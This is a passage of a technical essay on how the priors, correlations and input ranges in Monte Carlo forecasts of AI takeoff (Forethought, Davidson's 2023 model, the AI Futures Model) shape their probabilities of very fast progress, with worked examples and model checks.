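If compute does not grow, the ratio of software growth to labour growth is λα/β, which is exactly r. If compute grows as fast as labour, the ratio is λ/β, and the modeler has to multiply it by α to get r. A measured ratio of 1.4 would then mean an r of 0.42 at α = 0.3 and 0.98 at α = 0.7, so r is again proportional to α.

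Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research staff and computing power for experiments have both roughly tripled each year, which is close to the second case. Forethought argues that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies cannot run more of these experiments than before. On that view, the effective growth in compute was small, so Forethought lowers r by only a quarter to account for it. The size of that correction should depend on α, but in the simulation it does not.

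The defence does not cover the initial speed-up. Under the simulation's equation for software growth, the 900-fold rise in research labour multiplies the pace by 900^p, which is 2.8 at p = 0.15, 7.7 at p = 0.3 and 59 at p = 0.6. The separate formula behind the 15-fold estimate never gives less than this, because it does not apply the crowding penalty to faster thinking. Yet the simulation can combine p = 0.6 with a speed-up of only 2. The speed-up is below 900^p in just over half of the simulation's draws, and below half of 900^p in 31% of them. The halving allows for easy gains that earlier AI systems will already have found.

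Forethought has other evidence on the speed-up, including surveys, so its estimate need not follow the equation exactly. But the rest of the simulation uses a doubling-time rule that comes from the same equation. A simple fix is to draw p first, calculate 900^p, and multiply by an error term wide enough to cover the disagreement with the surveys.

### A cause that changes several parameters

Progress before full automation affects several of the model's inputs. If AI systems that automate only part of the research have already greatly improved software, software is closer to its effective limits and further improvements are harder to find. Forethought gives the example of an AI that could speed up software progress thirtyfold, but arrives after earlier systems have sped it up tenfold.

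The version of the model that starts from today's systems has medians of 1.7 for r and 14 orders of magnitude for the distance to the limits. Since r falls in a straight line to zero at the limits, each order of magnitude gained early takes away one-fourteenth of the starting value:

| Gain before full automation | Distance left | r at full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 13 | 1.58 |
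| 3 orders of magnitude | 11 | 1.34 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 8 | 0.97 |

In the main version, Forethought gets 1.2 instead of 1.34 because it assumes ten orders of magnitude in this step. If the early gain is large, takeoff starts below the acceleration threshold and has less room for further gains, whereas if it is small, both conditions favour a long acceleration. Drawing the parameters independently produces these combinations only by chance.

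This link is weak, though. If the early gain is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6 orders of magnitude, it accounts for a quarter of the variance in Forethought's prior for the distance but only about 5% of the variance in log r, so the correlation between the two is about 0.1. Forethought also uses the distance to estimate r, which strengthens the link somewhat.

When the modeler knows what makes two parameters move together, it is better to simulate that cause than to guess a correlation. The modeler can draw the early gain first, then use it to calculate both r and the remaining distance to the limits. The version that starts from today's systems does something close to this, because r falls and software approaches the limits within each run.

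### Errors that the modeler repeats

Two parameters can be unrelated in the world and still be correlated in the modeler's uncertainty. For example, Forethought counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. This conversion doubles its estimate of r and also shortens the assumed doubling time of software before automation from six months to three.

If the true conversion is 1.5, the median of r falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and the doubling time rises from three months to four. If the true conversion is 2.5, the median of r rises to 1.5 and the doubling time falls to 2.4 months. The error in the doubling time partly cancels in forecasts measured in years of progress, but not in forecasts measured in doublings of software. The simulation draws r while keeping the doubling time fixed, so it ignores that both depend on the conversion.

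Broader attitudes can have the same effect. Someone who underrates the need for large experiments will probably set the initial speed-up and r too high, and may also expect good returns to last until software is close to its limits. These errors are correlated even if the person estimates each parameter separately.

A modeler can estimate the correlation between two estimates from how much of their error they share. Suppose each estimate could be off by a factor of 3, and a common bias could account for a factor of 2. On a log scale, the common part is ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63 of the total width. The correlation is the square of this, 0.4. If the common bias is only a factor of 1.5, the correlation is 0.14. The modeler still has to guess the common factor, but it is easier to argue about than the correlation itself.

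### Putting a correlation into the simulation

Most simulations of this kind mix priors of different shapes, so ordinary correlation is awkward to use because it changes when, for example, the modeler replaces r with log r. Rank correlation avoids this by replacing each value with its position from lowest to highest and correlating the positions. Since r and log r put the draws in the same order, they have the same rank correlation with any other parameter.

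A modeler can also estimate such a correlation by asking how likely the speed-up is to be above its median if r turns out to be above its own. Under the method described below, an answer of 50% means no correlation, 60% means a correlation of about 0.3, and 75% means about 0.7.

The usual method uses a copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes how quantities depend on one another but not how each is distributed. *Copulas* (Ruppert, 2011) presents Abe Sklar's theorem that any joint distribution splits into a copula and the single-variable distributions. A modeler can therefore keep the chosen priors and add the dependence afterwards.

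The Gaussian copula borrows its dependence from the bell curve. The documentation from Nixtla, a maker of forecasting software, gives the steps, which work as follows for r and the initial speed-up at a correlation of 0.7:

1. Draw two correlated values from the standard normal distribution. Suppose the first is 1. The second is 0.7 times the first plus 0.714 times a fresh random number, and if that number is 0.3, the second value is 0.914.
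2. Convert each value to its percentile on the bell curve. Here these are the 84th and the 82nd.
3. Read off the same percentiles from the priors. The 84th percentile of Forethought's prior for r is 2.5, and the 82nd percentile of its prior for the speed-up is 19.

Repeating this gives pairs that follow both original priors and have a rank correlation of 0.68. Some distributions have no convenient formula for the last step. For these, the modeler can draw independently from each distribution, then reorder the draws to match the ranks from the copula, as MathWorks' *Generate Correlated Data Using Rank Correlation* shows.

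The correlations also have to be consistent with one another. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. A model with 20 parameters has 190 pairs, so it is easy to choose correlations that no joint distribution can satisfy.

#### The weak link in the tails

Under a Gaussian copula, the dependence between two parameters weakens at extreme values. With a correlation of 0.7, if one parameter is in the top 10% of its distribution, the other has a 47% chance of being in its own top 10%. That probability falls to 27% for the top 1% and 16% for the top 0.1%, and it approaches zero further into the tail for any correlation below 1.

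A Gaussian copula makes it rare for several parameters to be extreme together, which matters if the cause of one extreme value would also produce the others. A new AI paradigm, for example, might raise the initial speed-up, r and the distance to limits all at once. A t-copula, built from Student's t-distribution instead of the normal distribution, adds dependence between extreme values, as Nixtla notes. With the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, a setting that controls how heavy the tails are, the probability of a second extreme value, given a first, levels off at about 39%.

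The t-copula also has a drawback, which is that it links low extremes as tightly as high ones, with no stated reason for either link. For takeoff, it is usually clearer to use a mixture that first draws a regime, such as a new paradigm or a stall, and then draws the parameters given that regime. The parameters can be independent within each regime, and they will still reach extreme values together across the whole simulation.

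### Keeping only draws that fit the present

Correlations can also appear without anyone choosing them, when a modeler runs each draw up to the present day and rejects those that don't match what has already happened, such as the recent pace of software progress. Statisticians call this conditioning on the data.

Suppose a model treats today's pace as the return to research multiplied by the growth of research effort. Both factors have independent lognormal priors, each with a log standard deviation of 0.69. The modeler knows the pace to within about 20% and keeps prior draws in proportion to how well they match it. In the surviving draws, the log standard deviation of each factor is still 0.50, but their correlation is −0.92, because a high return fits the data only with slow growth in effort.

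The data narrow the range of the product a lot but the range of each factor only a little. If the modeler publishes the two factors' ranges separately and someone else draws from them independently, the log standard deviation of the pace goes back up from 0.20 to 0.70. To avoid this, the modeler should store and share each surviving draw as a complete set of parameter values.

Conditioning on today's growth constrains r after full automation only if the model has a rule linking that value to r today, and that rule is itself a guess. Conditioning also counts the same evidence twice if the modeler already used today's growth to set the priors.

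### How two larger models draw their inputs

Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, uses both chosen correlations and rejection. It covers a longer period than the Forethought simulation, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. Two of its most important inputs are the training requirement and the gap. The training requirement is the computing power needed to train AI for all of those tasks with 2020 algorithms. The gap is how many orders of magnitude less computing power would be enough for 20% of them.

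Davidson gave each parameter conservative, best-guess and aggressive values. For each of 10,000 runs, the model picks the conservative or the aggressive side with equal probability, then draws from a log-uniform distribution between that value and the best guess. The training requirement instead comes from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra that compares AI training with the human brain.

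The report names three correlations as the most important:

- **Growth of investment in different areas of AI, strong.** If spending on software research grows quickly, spending on hardware research probably will too.
- **Training requirement and gap, medium.** If full automation needs some especially costly form of training, simpler training is more likely to be enough for the first 20% of tasks, so a higher requirement goes with a wider gap.
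- **Training requirement and growth of investment, medium.** A lower requirement means that investment starts from a lower base, so it can grow faster.

Each correlation has a stated reason that a critic can dispute. Davidson thinks he set the correlations too high, which makes extreme outcomes too likely. He also points out that his draws never fall outside the conservative and aggressive values, which makes extreme outcomes too unlikely. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

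The model then discards combinations in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. For example, a training requirement of 10^30 operations and a gap of eight orders of magnitude would put 20% automation at 10^22 operations, but Davidson cites a training run that had already used 300 times that many. In such cases, the model redraws the other parameters but keeps the training requirement, because Bio Anchors had already taken into account that such AI did not seem close, and redrawing the requirement would count the same evidence twice.

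These rejections lower the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Davidson had already linked a low requirement to a narrow gap by entering a medium correlation, and the rejections make that correlation stronger in the accepted runs. Anyone reviewing such a model should therefore ask for the correlations after rejection.

The code for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* uses rank correlations, which users can adjust for groups of parameters in a spreadsheet, according to the model's instructions. The same instructions describe the conservative and aggressive values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, while Open Philanthropy's report treats them as hard limits. If they are percentiles, a tenth of the draws for each parameter fall outside the range, which hard limits would not allow, so both descriptions cannot be true of the same run. The difference affects the same tails that the correlations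 stretch.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) builds many of the links between parameters into the simulation. Each run uses the same formulas from before AI automates coding, through the automation of research, to superintelligence. One assumption about how much a shortage of computing power slows research therefore affects both when coding is automated and how fast AI progresses afterwards. AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, also carries over from one stage to the next. The Forethought simulation instead draws the conditions on the day of full automation separately.

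The AI Futures Model also fits the present by calculation instead of by rejecting runs that don't match it. It draws the coding automation curve through two points, today's estimated speed-up from AI and the level of effective compute at which AI automates all coding. A run that sets this compute requirement higher gets a flatter curve, so the requirement and the steepness of the curve are correlated without anyone entering a coefficient.

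The project then repeats the simulation with different parameter settings, only some of which rest on data. Shared formulas and calibration do not show whether it draws the remaining inputs independently, so a reader who wants to rely on the extreme outcomes would need to check the sampling code for a correlation matrix. How quickly research taste improves and how quickly new ideas become harder to find deserve particular attention, because whether better research taste alone can make progress accelerate depends on which is stronger. A modeler who is too optimistic about AI progress will probably set the first too high and the second too low, and a pessimist will do the reverse. Both errors push the speed of takeoff in the same direction, so independent draws would make very fast and very slow takeoffs look less likely than they should.

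## How wide ranges produce high probabilities of very fast takeoff

Correlations between parameters affect how often extreme values occur together. The width of each parameter's range limits how extreme its values can be, and wide ranges alone can create a large probability of acceleration.

Take a log-uniform prior on r, the returns to software research, with a median m and a width factor k, so that it runs from m/k to mk. On a log scale, the whole range has length 2 ln k. If 1 lies inside the range, the part above 1 has length ln m + ln k. Dividing the second length by the first gives the chance that progress accelerates:

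P(r > 1) = 1/2 + ln m / (2 ln k)

The first term is even odds. The second is the contribution of the median, and it shrinks as k grows. For any other threshold x inside the range, ln m becomes ln(m/x). Here are the results for two medians:

| Width factor k | Median 0.7: r above 1 | Median 0.7: r above 2 | Median 1.2: r above 1 | Median 1.2: r above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
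| 3 | 34% | 2% | 58% | 27% |
| 10 | 42% | 27% | 54% | 39% |

A modeler with a median of 0.7 expects progress to slow down. If k is below 1.43, the whole range lies below 1, so the prior gives acceleration zero probability. Widening the range to k = 3 raises that probability to one in three, even though the modeler has found no evidence for acceleration and has only become less sure.

If the median of r stays at 1.2, widening the range lowers the chance of acceleration from 72% to 54% but raises the chance that r is above 2 from zero to 39%.

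Widening the range raises the probability of acceleration mostly at first. At a median of 0.7, going from k = 1.5 to k = 3 adds 28 percentage points, and going from 3 to 10 adds only 8 more. The probability that r is above 2, however, stays near zero until k passes 3, then climbs to 27% at k = 10. Forethought's prior, which has a much higher median and a narrower range, also gives 27%. So two people can disagree about whether progress will probably speed up and still agree on the chance of a very high r.

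The effect doesn't depend on hard bounds. If we treat the same three ranges around 0.7 as the 90% intervals of lognormal priors, the chance of acceleration rises from 7% to 30% to 40% as the range widens.

### From high returns to high speed

Without effective limits, any r above 1 leads to infinitely good software in a finite time. If the first doubling takes t₁, that time is the sum of a geometric series:

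t₁ / (1 − 2^(p(1/r − 1)))

At the median initial speed-up of 8 and the median p of 0.3, software becomes infinite after 38 months if r = 1.05, 11 months if r = 1.2, 3.8 months if r = 2 and 2.7 months if r = 3.6. If r is 1 or below, the series doesn't converge and software always stays finite. At these medians, any r above 1.18 gives infinite software within a year, and about half of Forethought's prior for r lies above that value.

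The jump from finite to infinite at r = 1 exaggerates how much the threshold matters early on. In one year without limits, an r of 0.95 would produce 3.4 years of AI progress and an r of 1.05 would produce 4.8. The infinity comes from applying the same rule to doublings far beyond any researchers have observed.

Forethought's effective limits prevent it. Running the doubling-time rule with different limits, and the other inputs at their medians, gives these amounts of progress in the first year:

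| Starting r | No limit | Limit 6 years away | Limit 11 years away | Limit 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.9 years | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | infinite after 11 months | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 3.6 | infinite after 2.7 months | about 6 | about 11 | about 16 |

The limit hardly matters when r is low, because software never gets near it. But when r is 3.6, software nearly reaches the limit within the year, so the size of the takeoff depends almost entirely on the modeler's guess about where the limit is. The simulation's most extreme results therefore depend on its least supported input.

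These high probabilities also depend on how wide the input ranges are. With every input at its median, the model gives 4.4 years of progress in one year. With r and p at their medians, even the highest initial speed-up (32) and the most distant limit (16 years) give only about 8.5 years. A modeler who ran the model once on best guesses would conclude that ten years of progress in one year cannot happen. Forethought's 18% comes entirely from giving the inputs ranges, and mostly from the upper part of the range for r.

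If we hold the other inputs at their medians, three years of progress in one year requires an r of about 1, and ten years requires about 2.2. The width formula alone then gives a rough forecast. For a median of 1.2 and k = 3, it puts the probability of three years in one at 58%, compared with 57% in the full simulation, and the probability of ten years in one at 22%, compared with 18%. With the same median, the ten-year probability is zero at k = 1.5 and 37% at k = 10. A median of 0.7 with k = 10 gives 25%, so a modeler who expects a slowdown but is very uncertain would give ten years in one a higher probability than Forethought does.

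### A variant with higher inputs

Forethought's gradual-boost variant, which starts from today's systems, shows how much higher inputs can change the ten-year figure. It keeps the width factor for r at 3 but raises the median from 1.2 to 1.7 and moves the limits three years further away. By the width formula, the chance that r starts above 1 rises from 58% to 74%. The chance that the limits leave room for ten years of progress rises from 60% to 90%.

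In the runs that Forethought compared, the chance of ten years' progress within one year rose from 17% to 32%, and the chance of ten years' progress within four months rose from 12% to 24%. The chance of three years' progress within one year barely changed. Forethought says the more aggressive inputs are "presumably" why the results are more dramatic.

That is plausible, but the variant is not a clean test because it also changes the model. In the main version, the full speed-up arrives on the first day. In the variant, AI initially adds 10% to the pace of software progress, and the boost builds up over five years while computing power grows about 4,000-fold. Software improves during those years, so by the time the boost is complete, r has already fallen and software is closer to its limits. This makes a fast takeoff less likely, while the higher inputs make it more likely. The published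 figures show only the combined effect.

Another variant kept the same inputs but changed the model, requiring training runs to get shorter as progress speeds up. This uses up some of the software gains and dampens both acceleration and slowdown. The ten-year figure rose from 17% to 19%. This supports Forethought's explanation a little, although the two variants change the model too differently for a firm comparison. Running the main version with the earlier variant's inputs would show how much of that variant's rise comes from the inputs.

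### The case for wide ranges

A narrow range can be much more misleading than a wide one. The best-known demonstration is *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is the apparent conflict between the enormous number of planets and the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, and the paper argues that this conflict comes from treating guesses as known values.

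"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with an invented example. Suppose intelligent life arises around a star only if nine things happen, and each has a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, the chance of intelligent life around a given star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 stars with intelligent life, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we instead draw each probability at random from its range, the galaxy has no intelligent life 21% of the time. The results differ because random draws sometimes produce several low values together, and a calculation that uses only middle values leaves those cases out.

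The real calculation uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the number of years a civilisation remains detectable. When Sandberg and colleagues randomly combined published estimates of each factor, the median was 100 civilisations, but there was a 30% chance that the expected number was below one. They treat this as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. With their own, wider ranges, the median fell to 0.32 and the chance that we are alone in the galaxy rose to 52%. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe was 38%. The average was 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, because a few draws gave crowded galaxies.

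Most of this comes from a single input, the rate at which life begins on a suitable planet. Sandberg and colleagues gave it a lognormal prior with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was still 41%. On a normal distribution, 41% corresponds to a point 0.23 standard deviations below the median, which here is about 11 orders of magnitude. If the standard deviation were 5 orders of magnitude, the same point would be 2.3 standard deviations below the median, and the chance would be about 1%. Widening the prior moves this probability towards 50%, as it does for r.

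So the argument depends on the reasons for the wide range, and Sandberg and colleagues give some. Life might be able to begin throughout whole oceans or only in thin films near geothermal heat, and these volumes differ by 20 orders of magnitude or more. If the first living system had to assemble by chance, the rate at which life begins would fall exponentially with the number of parts, so modest uncertainty about the number of parts becomes enormous uncertainty about the rate. Because more uncertainty strengthens their conclusion, they used a range at the narrow end of what they thought defensible.

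*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that an empty galaxy should not surprise us, which is a weaker claim than saying that the galaxy is empty. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Sandberg calls this conclusion "a statement about knowledge and priors, not a measurement".

The equivalent claim about takeoff is that ten years of progress in one year should not be unthinkable, even to someone whose best guess is 4.4 years. That claim is sound, but by the same caution, a modeler who makes it would have to use the narrowest defensible range for r, because a wider range again strengthens the conclusion. With a median of 1.2 and the other inputs at their medians, ten years in one becomes possible once k passes about 1.8. The published 90% interval for computer vision alone corresponds to a factor of only 1.7. Allowing for error in each of the adjustments behind the median gave a factor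 of 2.7, and using that as k gives a 19% chance. The claim therefore holds under a cautious choice of width, but only if the errors in the adjustments are real and the median is about right.

The two cases also differ in that Sandberg and colleagues updated their priors on the results of astronomers' searches for aliens. Depending on which observations they used, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy rose to between 53% and 99.6%. The widest priors moved most. The median fraction of suitable planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by at most a factor of 2. A wide prior does little harm if strong evidence follows it, but the prior on r goes into the forecast without any such update.

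### The dispute over AI 2027

In AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. A forecast released with the scenario estimated when AI would match a leading company's best engineer at every coding task while being faster and cheaper. It drew on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that AI can complete with a given reliability.

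The forecast depended heavily on whether the time horizon would grow exponentially, with every doubling equally hard, or superexponentially, with each doubling easier than the last. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put 45% on each and 10% on slower growth. He later explained in a podcast interview, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), that he had thought superexponential growth more likely, but there was little empirical support and others disagreed, so "maybe I'll just give similar weight to both of them". Equal weights like these mostly reflect a lack of knowledge, as does a very wide range for r.

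An online writer known as titotal published a long critique. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, set out the objections and answered them. One objection concerned the superexponential curve itself. If the first doubling takes t₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after

t₁ / (1 − d)

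This is the same series as for r, with d in place of 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The current time horizon does not appear in it, so, as titotal pointed out, changing only the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds would not change the date when the horizon becomes infinite.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that nobody should change only the starting point. In their view, the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so an AI with a far shorter time horizon would also have a slower current doubling time, and the whole curve would move to a later date. This answers the puzzle about nanoseconds. It leaves the date dependent on t₁ and d, and d is very hard to estimate. If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 33 months at d = 0.85, 50 months at 0.9, 100 months at 0.95 and about 42 years at 0.99. (In the forecast, d multiplies the effective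 compute each doubling needs, not the months, but the sum works the same way.)

The original forecast set d at 0.9. For a later model, Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of various doublings without looking at what his answers implied for d, then compared the formula with those answers. The formula made progress at short time horizons too fast relative to progress at long ones, but he found no better formula that was equally simple. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because much lower values fit the past poorly. He told Filan that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape is one of the method's two big limitations.

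Another objection was that many different curves fit the past data and lead to very different futures. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed. They also agreed that the recent speed-up in time horizons was not strong evidence for their curve. They nevertheless concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%, for two reasons that do not depend on the data:

- **The end point.** An AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never gets there, so growth must become faster than exponential at some stage.
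- **General skills.** Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes many separate pieces of knowledge. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction, which help with all long tasks at once.

By August 2026, Lifland put the probability of superexponential growth at 90%, as he told Filan. That estimate is based on arguments and is better founded than the original 45%. But the arguments support acceleration at some point, and they are much weaker evidence of how soon or how sharp it will be, so a high probability of acceleration does not imply a high probability of very fast takeoff. Lifland noted that the 90% includes values such as d = 0.99, which are technically superexponential but barely speed anything up over the period that matters. Similarly, an r of 1.05 counts as acceleration but takes more than three years to reach infinity, even without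 limits.

Fixing a bug that titotal found made the forecast's median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. All the corrections together, including some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo rightly stress that 30% is still substantial. The episode also shows that correcting a model of this kind can nearly halve its headline probability without any new facts about AI.

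### Evidence and ignorance behind the same number

The deepest disagreement was about whether anyone should act on such a model. In titotal's view, people should not base life decisions on models that lack strong conceptual justification or empirical validation. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that some decisions require a guess about how fast AI will progress. A person choosing whether to go to law school has to bet on the next few decades, either assuming slow progress by ignoring AI or allowing for fast progress by avoiding major commitments.

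They add that "extreme uncertainty" can describe approaches that all look humble but give very different probabilities. Spreading the arrival of human-level AI evenly over the next 1,000 years implies a 1% chance in the next ten, while giving some weight to the views of the people building the systems implies a much higher chance.

Both sides have a point, because a probability can come from a lot of evidence or from very little, and the number alone does not reveal which. Suppose two modelers both give acceleration a 42% chance. Anna has good measurements that put r between 0.80 and 1.17, with a median of 0.97. Ben has a median of 0.7 and a width factor of 10, so his range runs from 0.07 to 7. Here is how their answers respond to changes:

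| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that r is above 1, log-uniform prior | 42% | 42% |
| Same range, prior flat over r | 47% | 87% |
| Same range, prior flat over 1/r | 37% | 6% |
| After a new measurement of r = 1.5 | 54% | 84% |
| After a new measurement of r = 0.5 | 25% | 4% |
| Chance that r is above 2, before any measurement | 0% | 27% |

(The new measurement has a typical error of a factor of 1.5, and both modelers update their log-uniform priors on it.)

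Changing the scale on which the prior is flat is a quick test of how much a probability depends on the prior. Switching between the two flat priors moves Anna's answer by ten percentage points and Ben's by 81. The same change moves the chance of acceleration for Forethought's range by almost 49 points. By this test, the 58% is closer to Ben's answer than to Anna's, even though the median behind it started from real data.

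The difference between Anna and Ben does not matter for a single bet on whether r is above 1, with no chance to learn more. Under standard decision theory, both should pay up to 42 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if r is above 1. The law school applicant is in roughly this position, since waiting ten years for better evidence is also a choice.

The difference matters a great deal when the stakes depend on how fast takeoff is. Anna can ignore preparations that only make sense if r is above 2, while Ben has to take them seriously. A policymaker told only that there is a "42% chance of acceleration" couldn't tell which of them to listen to. The difference also matters for combining forecasts, because if a third person with good measurements disagrees with both, Ben should move most of the way towards that person's view and Anna should not. This is one reason some forecasters prefer to report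 a range of probabilities when their evidence is thin.

It also affects whether to gather evidence before acting. A study that measures r to within a factor of 1.5 could move Ben's probability from 42% to 4% or 84%, so he should pay a lot for it and put off expensive decisions that can wait for the result. Anna gains much less from the same study and has less reason to wait.

For takeoff, however, the most relevant measurement can't be made until AI has taken over the research. If r is 3.6 and the other inputs are at their medians, software would then cover 90% of the distance to its limits in about 2.8 months. Any precaution that takes longer than this to put in place would have to begin earlier, while the probability of very fast takeoff still mostly reflects ignorance. Partly automated research could provide evidence sooner, and that evidence would move a prior like Ben's most.

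## Checking what the priors imply before trusting the forecast

A modeler who has chosen each range, shape and correlation separately still doesn't know what they imply together. Four checks help, and each is quick for a model that runs in seconds. The modeler can look at the outcomes the priors produce, vary one input at a time, estimate how much of the forecast's uncertainty comes from each input, and rerun the model with priors that a critic would choose.

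### Simulating from the priors

In a prior predictive check, the modeller draws each input from its prior, runs the model and judges whether the results are believable. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, reduce the check to one question: "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?" They warn against inspecting priors one parameter at a time, because priors that look harmless separately can together imply results that nobody believes.

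In *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017) predict fine dust at ground level from satellite readings, with both on a log scale. They tried the kind of prior that textbooks sometimes recommend as vague, giving the slope a standard deviation of 10. With a slope of 10, a satellite reading of 20 micrograms per cubic metre predicts about ten tonnes of dust per cubic metre, which is denser than steel. A tighter prior centred on a slope of 1 still produced occasional readings above 22,000 micrograms. Gabry and colleagues accepted that, because a prior should leave some room for extreme but possible data and none for the impossible. They also advise looking through individual simulated datasets, since a summary can hide strange ones.

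Unlike modelers who already have data, a takeoff modeler has no takeoffs to compare simulations with. The remaining option is to compare the simulations with reference values from knowledge of the field, which *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) mentions for prior checks.

In 18% of Forethought's simulation runs, ten years of AI progress happened within a year, and in 12% it happened within four months. So two thirds of the runs that fit ten years of progress into one year did so in four months or less. Ten years of progress takes 80 doublings of software, and 80 doublings in four months is one every day and a half. Engineers can compare that pace with what they know about how long it takes to train a model, test an idea and act on the result. Anyone who thinks 80 doublings have much less than a 12% chance of happening within four months has reason to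 look for a fault in the priors or the equations.

Modelers can abuse this check. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes how an inconveniently wide result can tempt modelers to "massage" their input ranges until the output looks better. The danger is greater in takeoff modeling because people disagree about the output itself. A modeler who narrows the range for r, the returns to software research, because a fast takeoff sounds absurd will get a slow takeoff and learn nothing. The check is useful only when the modeler's objection rests on knowledge that doesn't depend on a view about takeoff, such as how long experiments take, and when the modeler publishes the results from before and after the change.

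### Running the model backwards

The past is the best source of such knowledge. The steady-growth formula given earlier links the pace of software progress to r and to the growth of research labour and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that labour and compute had each roughly tripled every year (1.58 doublings). We can put Forethought's prior for r today (0.57 to 5.1, with a median of 1.7) into the formula to see how fast software should have been improving. Forethought's own figure for that pace is one doubling every three months.

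| Experiment compute in recent years | Median doubling time implied | Draws implying less than 1.5 months | Draws implying more than 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripled each year (α = 0.5) | 2.2 months | 32% | 5% |
| Effectively constant | 4.5 months | under 1% | 36% |

The second row follows Forethought's argument that companies can't run more of the most important experiments than before.

In both rows, 63% of the draws land within a factor of two of the assumed pace, which is respectable for a prior this wide. If compute counts in full, much of the upper part of the range for r would have made software improve faster than it did, and removing those draws would make a fast takeoff less likely. If compute was effectively constant, the misses are mostly in the lower part of the range, which would have made software improve too slowly. Part of the disagreement about r, which is unobserved,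 therefore becomes a disagreement about how researchers used their extra chips, and company records could help settle that. The backcast tests only today's r, so estimating r after full automation still relies on the assumption that returns fall in a straight line.

Later developments have allowed a check on Davidson's 2023 model, discussed earlier for its correlated inputs. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AI able to do all cognitive work by 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have both since improved faster than the modelers expected, and updating the inputs moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Much of that shift came from measurable inputs.

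### Changing one input at a time

In the next check, the modeler moves one input to its lowest and then its highest value while keeping the others at their medians. In Forethought's model with the doubling-time rule, setting every input to its median gives 4.4 years of progress in the first year.

| Input moved | Progress at its lowest value | Progress at its highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research, r (0.4 to 3.6) | about 1 year | about 11 years |
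| Initial speed-up (2 to 32) | 1.1 | about 6.5 |
| Distance to effective limits (6 to 16 years) | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Diminishing returns to parallel labour, p (0.15 to 0.6) | 4.2 | 4.5 |

This is a quick way to find coding errors, and it shows which inputs can move the result on their own. But it would wrongly lead a modeler to ignore p, because it varies p only while the other inputs stay at their medians. At r = 1.2, progress first accelerates and then slows within the year, and p sharpens both, so its effects nearly cancel. At r = 3.6 they don't cancel, and the first four months produce about 2.4 years of progress if p is 0.15 and almost 11 years if p is 0.3.

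Saltelli and colleagues explain the weakness geometrically. If the possible inputs form a cube with the medians at its centre, moving one input at a time never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube. The ball fills 31% of the cube with four inputs, 0.25% with ten, and about one part in 40 million with twenty, so the method leaves most combinations untried. Very fast takeoffs come from several inputs being high together, so they are mostly outside the ball.

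#### Hidden links in Davidson's 2023 model

A critic found the best-known fault in Davidson's 2023 model by changing two inputs together: the training requirement for full automation, and the gap between that requirement and the one for the easiest 20% of tasks. The critic wanted to represent someone who now thinks the hardest tasks are harder than expected but has learned nothing about the easy ones. That means raising the full-automation requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 operations and the gap from four to seven orders of magnitude, which keeps the requirement for 20% automation at 10^32 operations.

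The model then had investors "waking up" to AI, which happens when AI automates 6% of tasks, about two and a half years *earlier*. The code explains why. It calculated the requirement for every level of automation from the same two inputs, by dividing the top requirement by powers of the gap's seventh root:

| Share of tasks automated | Before (operations) | After (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
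| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

Stretching the distances above 20% also stretched the distances below it, so the first few percent of tasks became about ten times easier to automate. When the critic rewrote the code so that the easy tasks depended only on the 20% level, the investors' date no longer moved, and going from 20% to full automation took 11 years instead of 8.6.

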